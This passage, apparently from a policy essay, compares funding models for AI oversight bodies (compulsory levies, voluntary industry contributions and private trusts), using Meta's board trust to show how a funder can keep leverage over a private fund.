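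Taxpayers pay nothing directly towards a levy-funded body, which is part of the attraction for Kalkar and colleagues. But the body could still count as publicly funded if the law compels payment and a public authority approves the budget, because the levy then works much like a tax reserved for one purpose. By that definition, their fund would be publicly funded even if a private nonprofit like the PCAOB ran it.

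The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would be a public body with voluntary industry money, and Koivula and Tlaie's fund would be private. The content board that Meta set up for its social networks shows the limits of a private fund. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust to support the board for six years, but the board still relies on Meta to add more. A developer that disliked a finding could similarly stop contributing to a voluntary AI fund, but under a compulsory levy it would still owe next year's payment.
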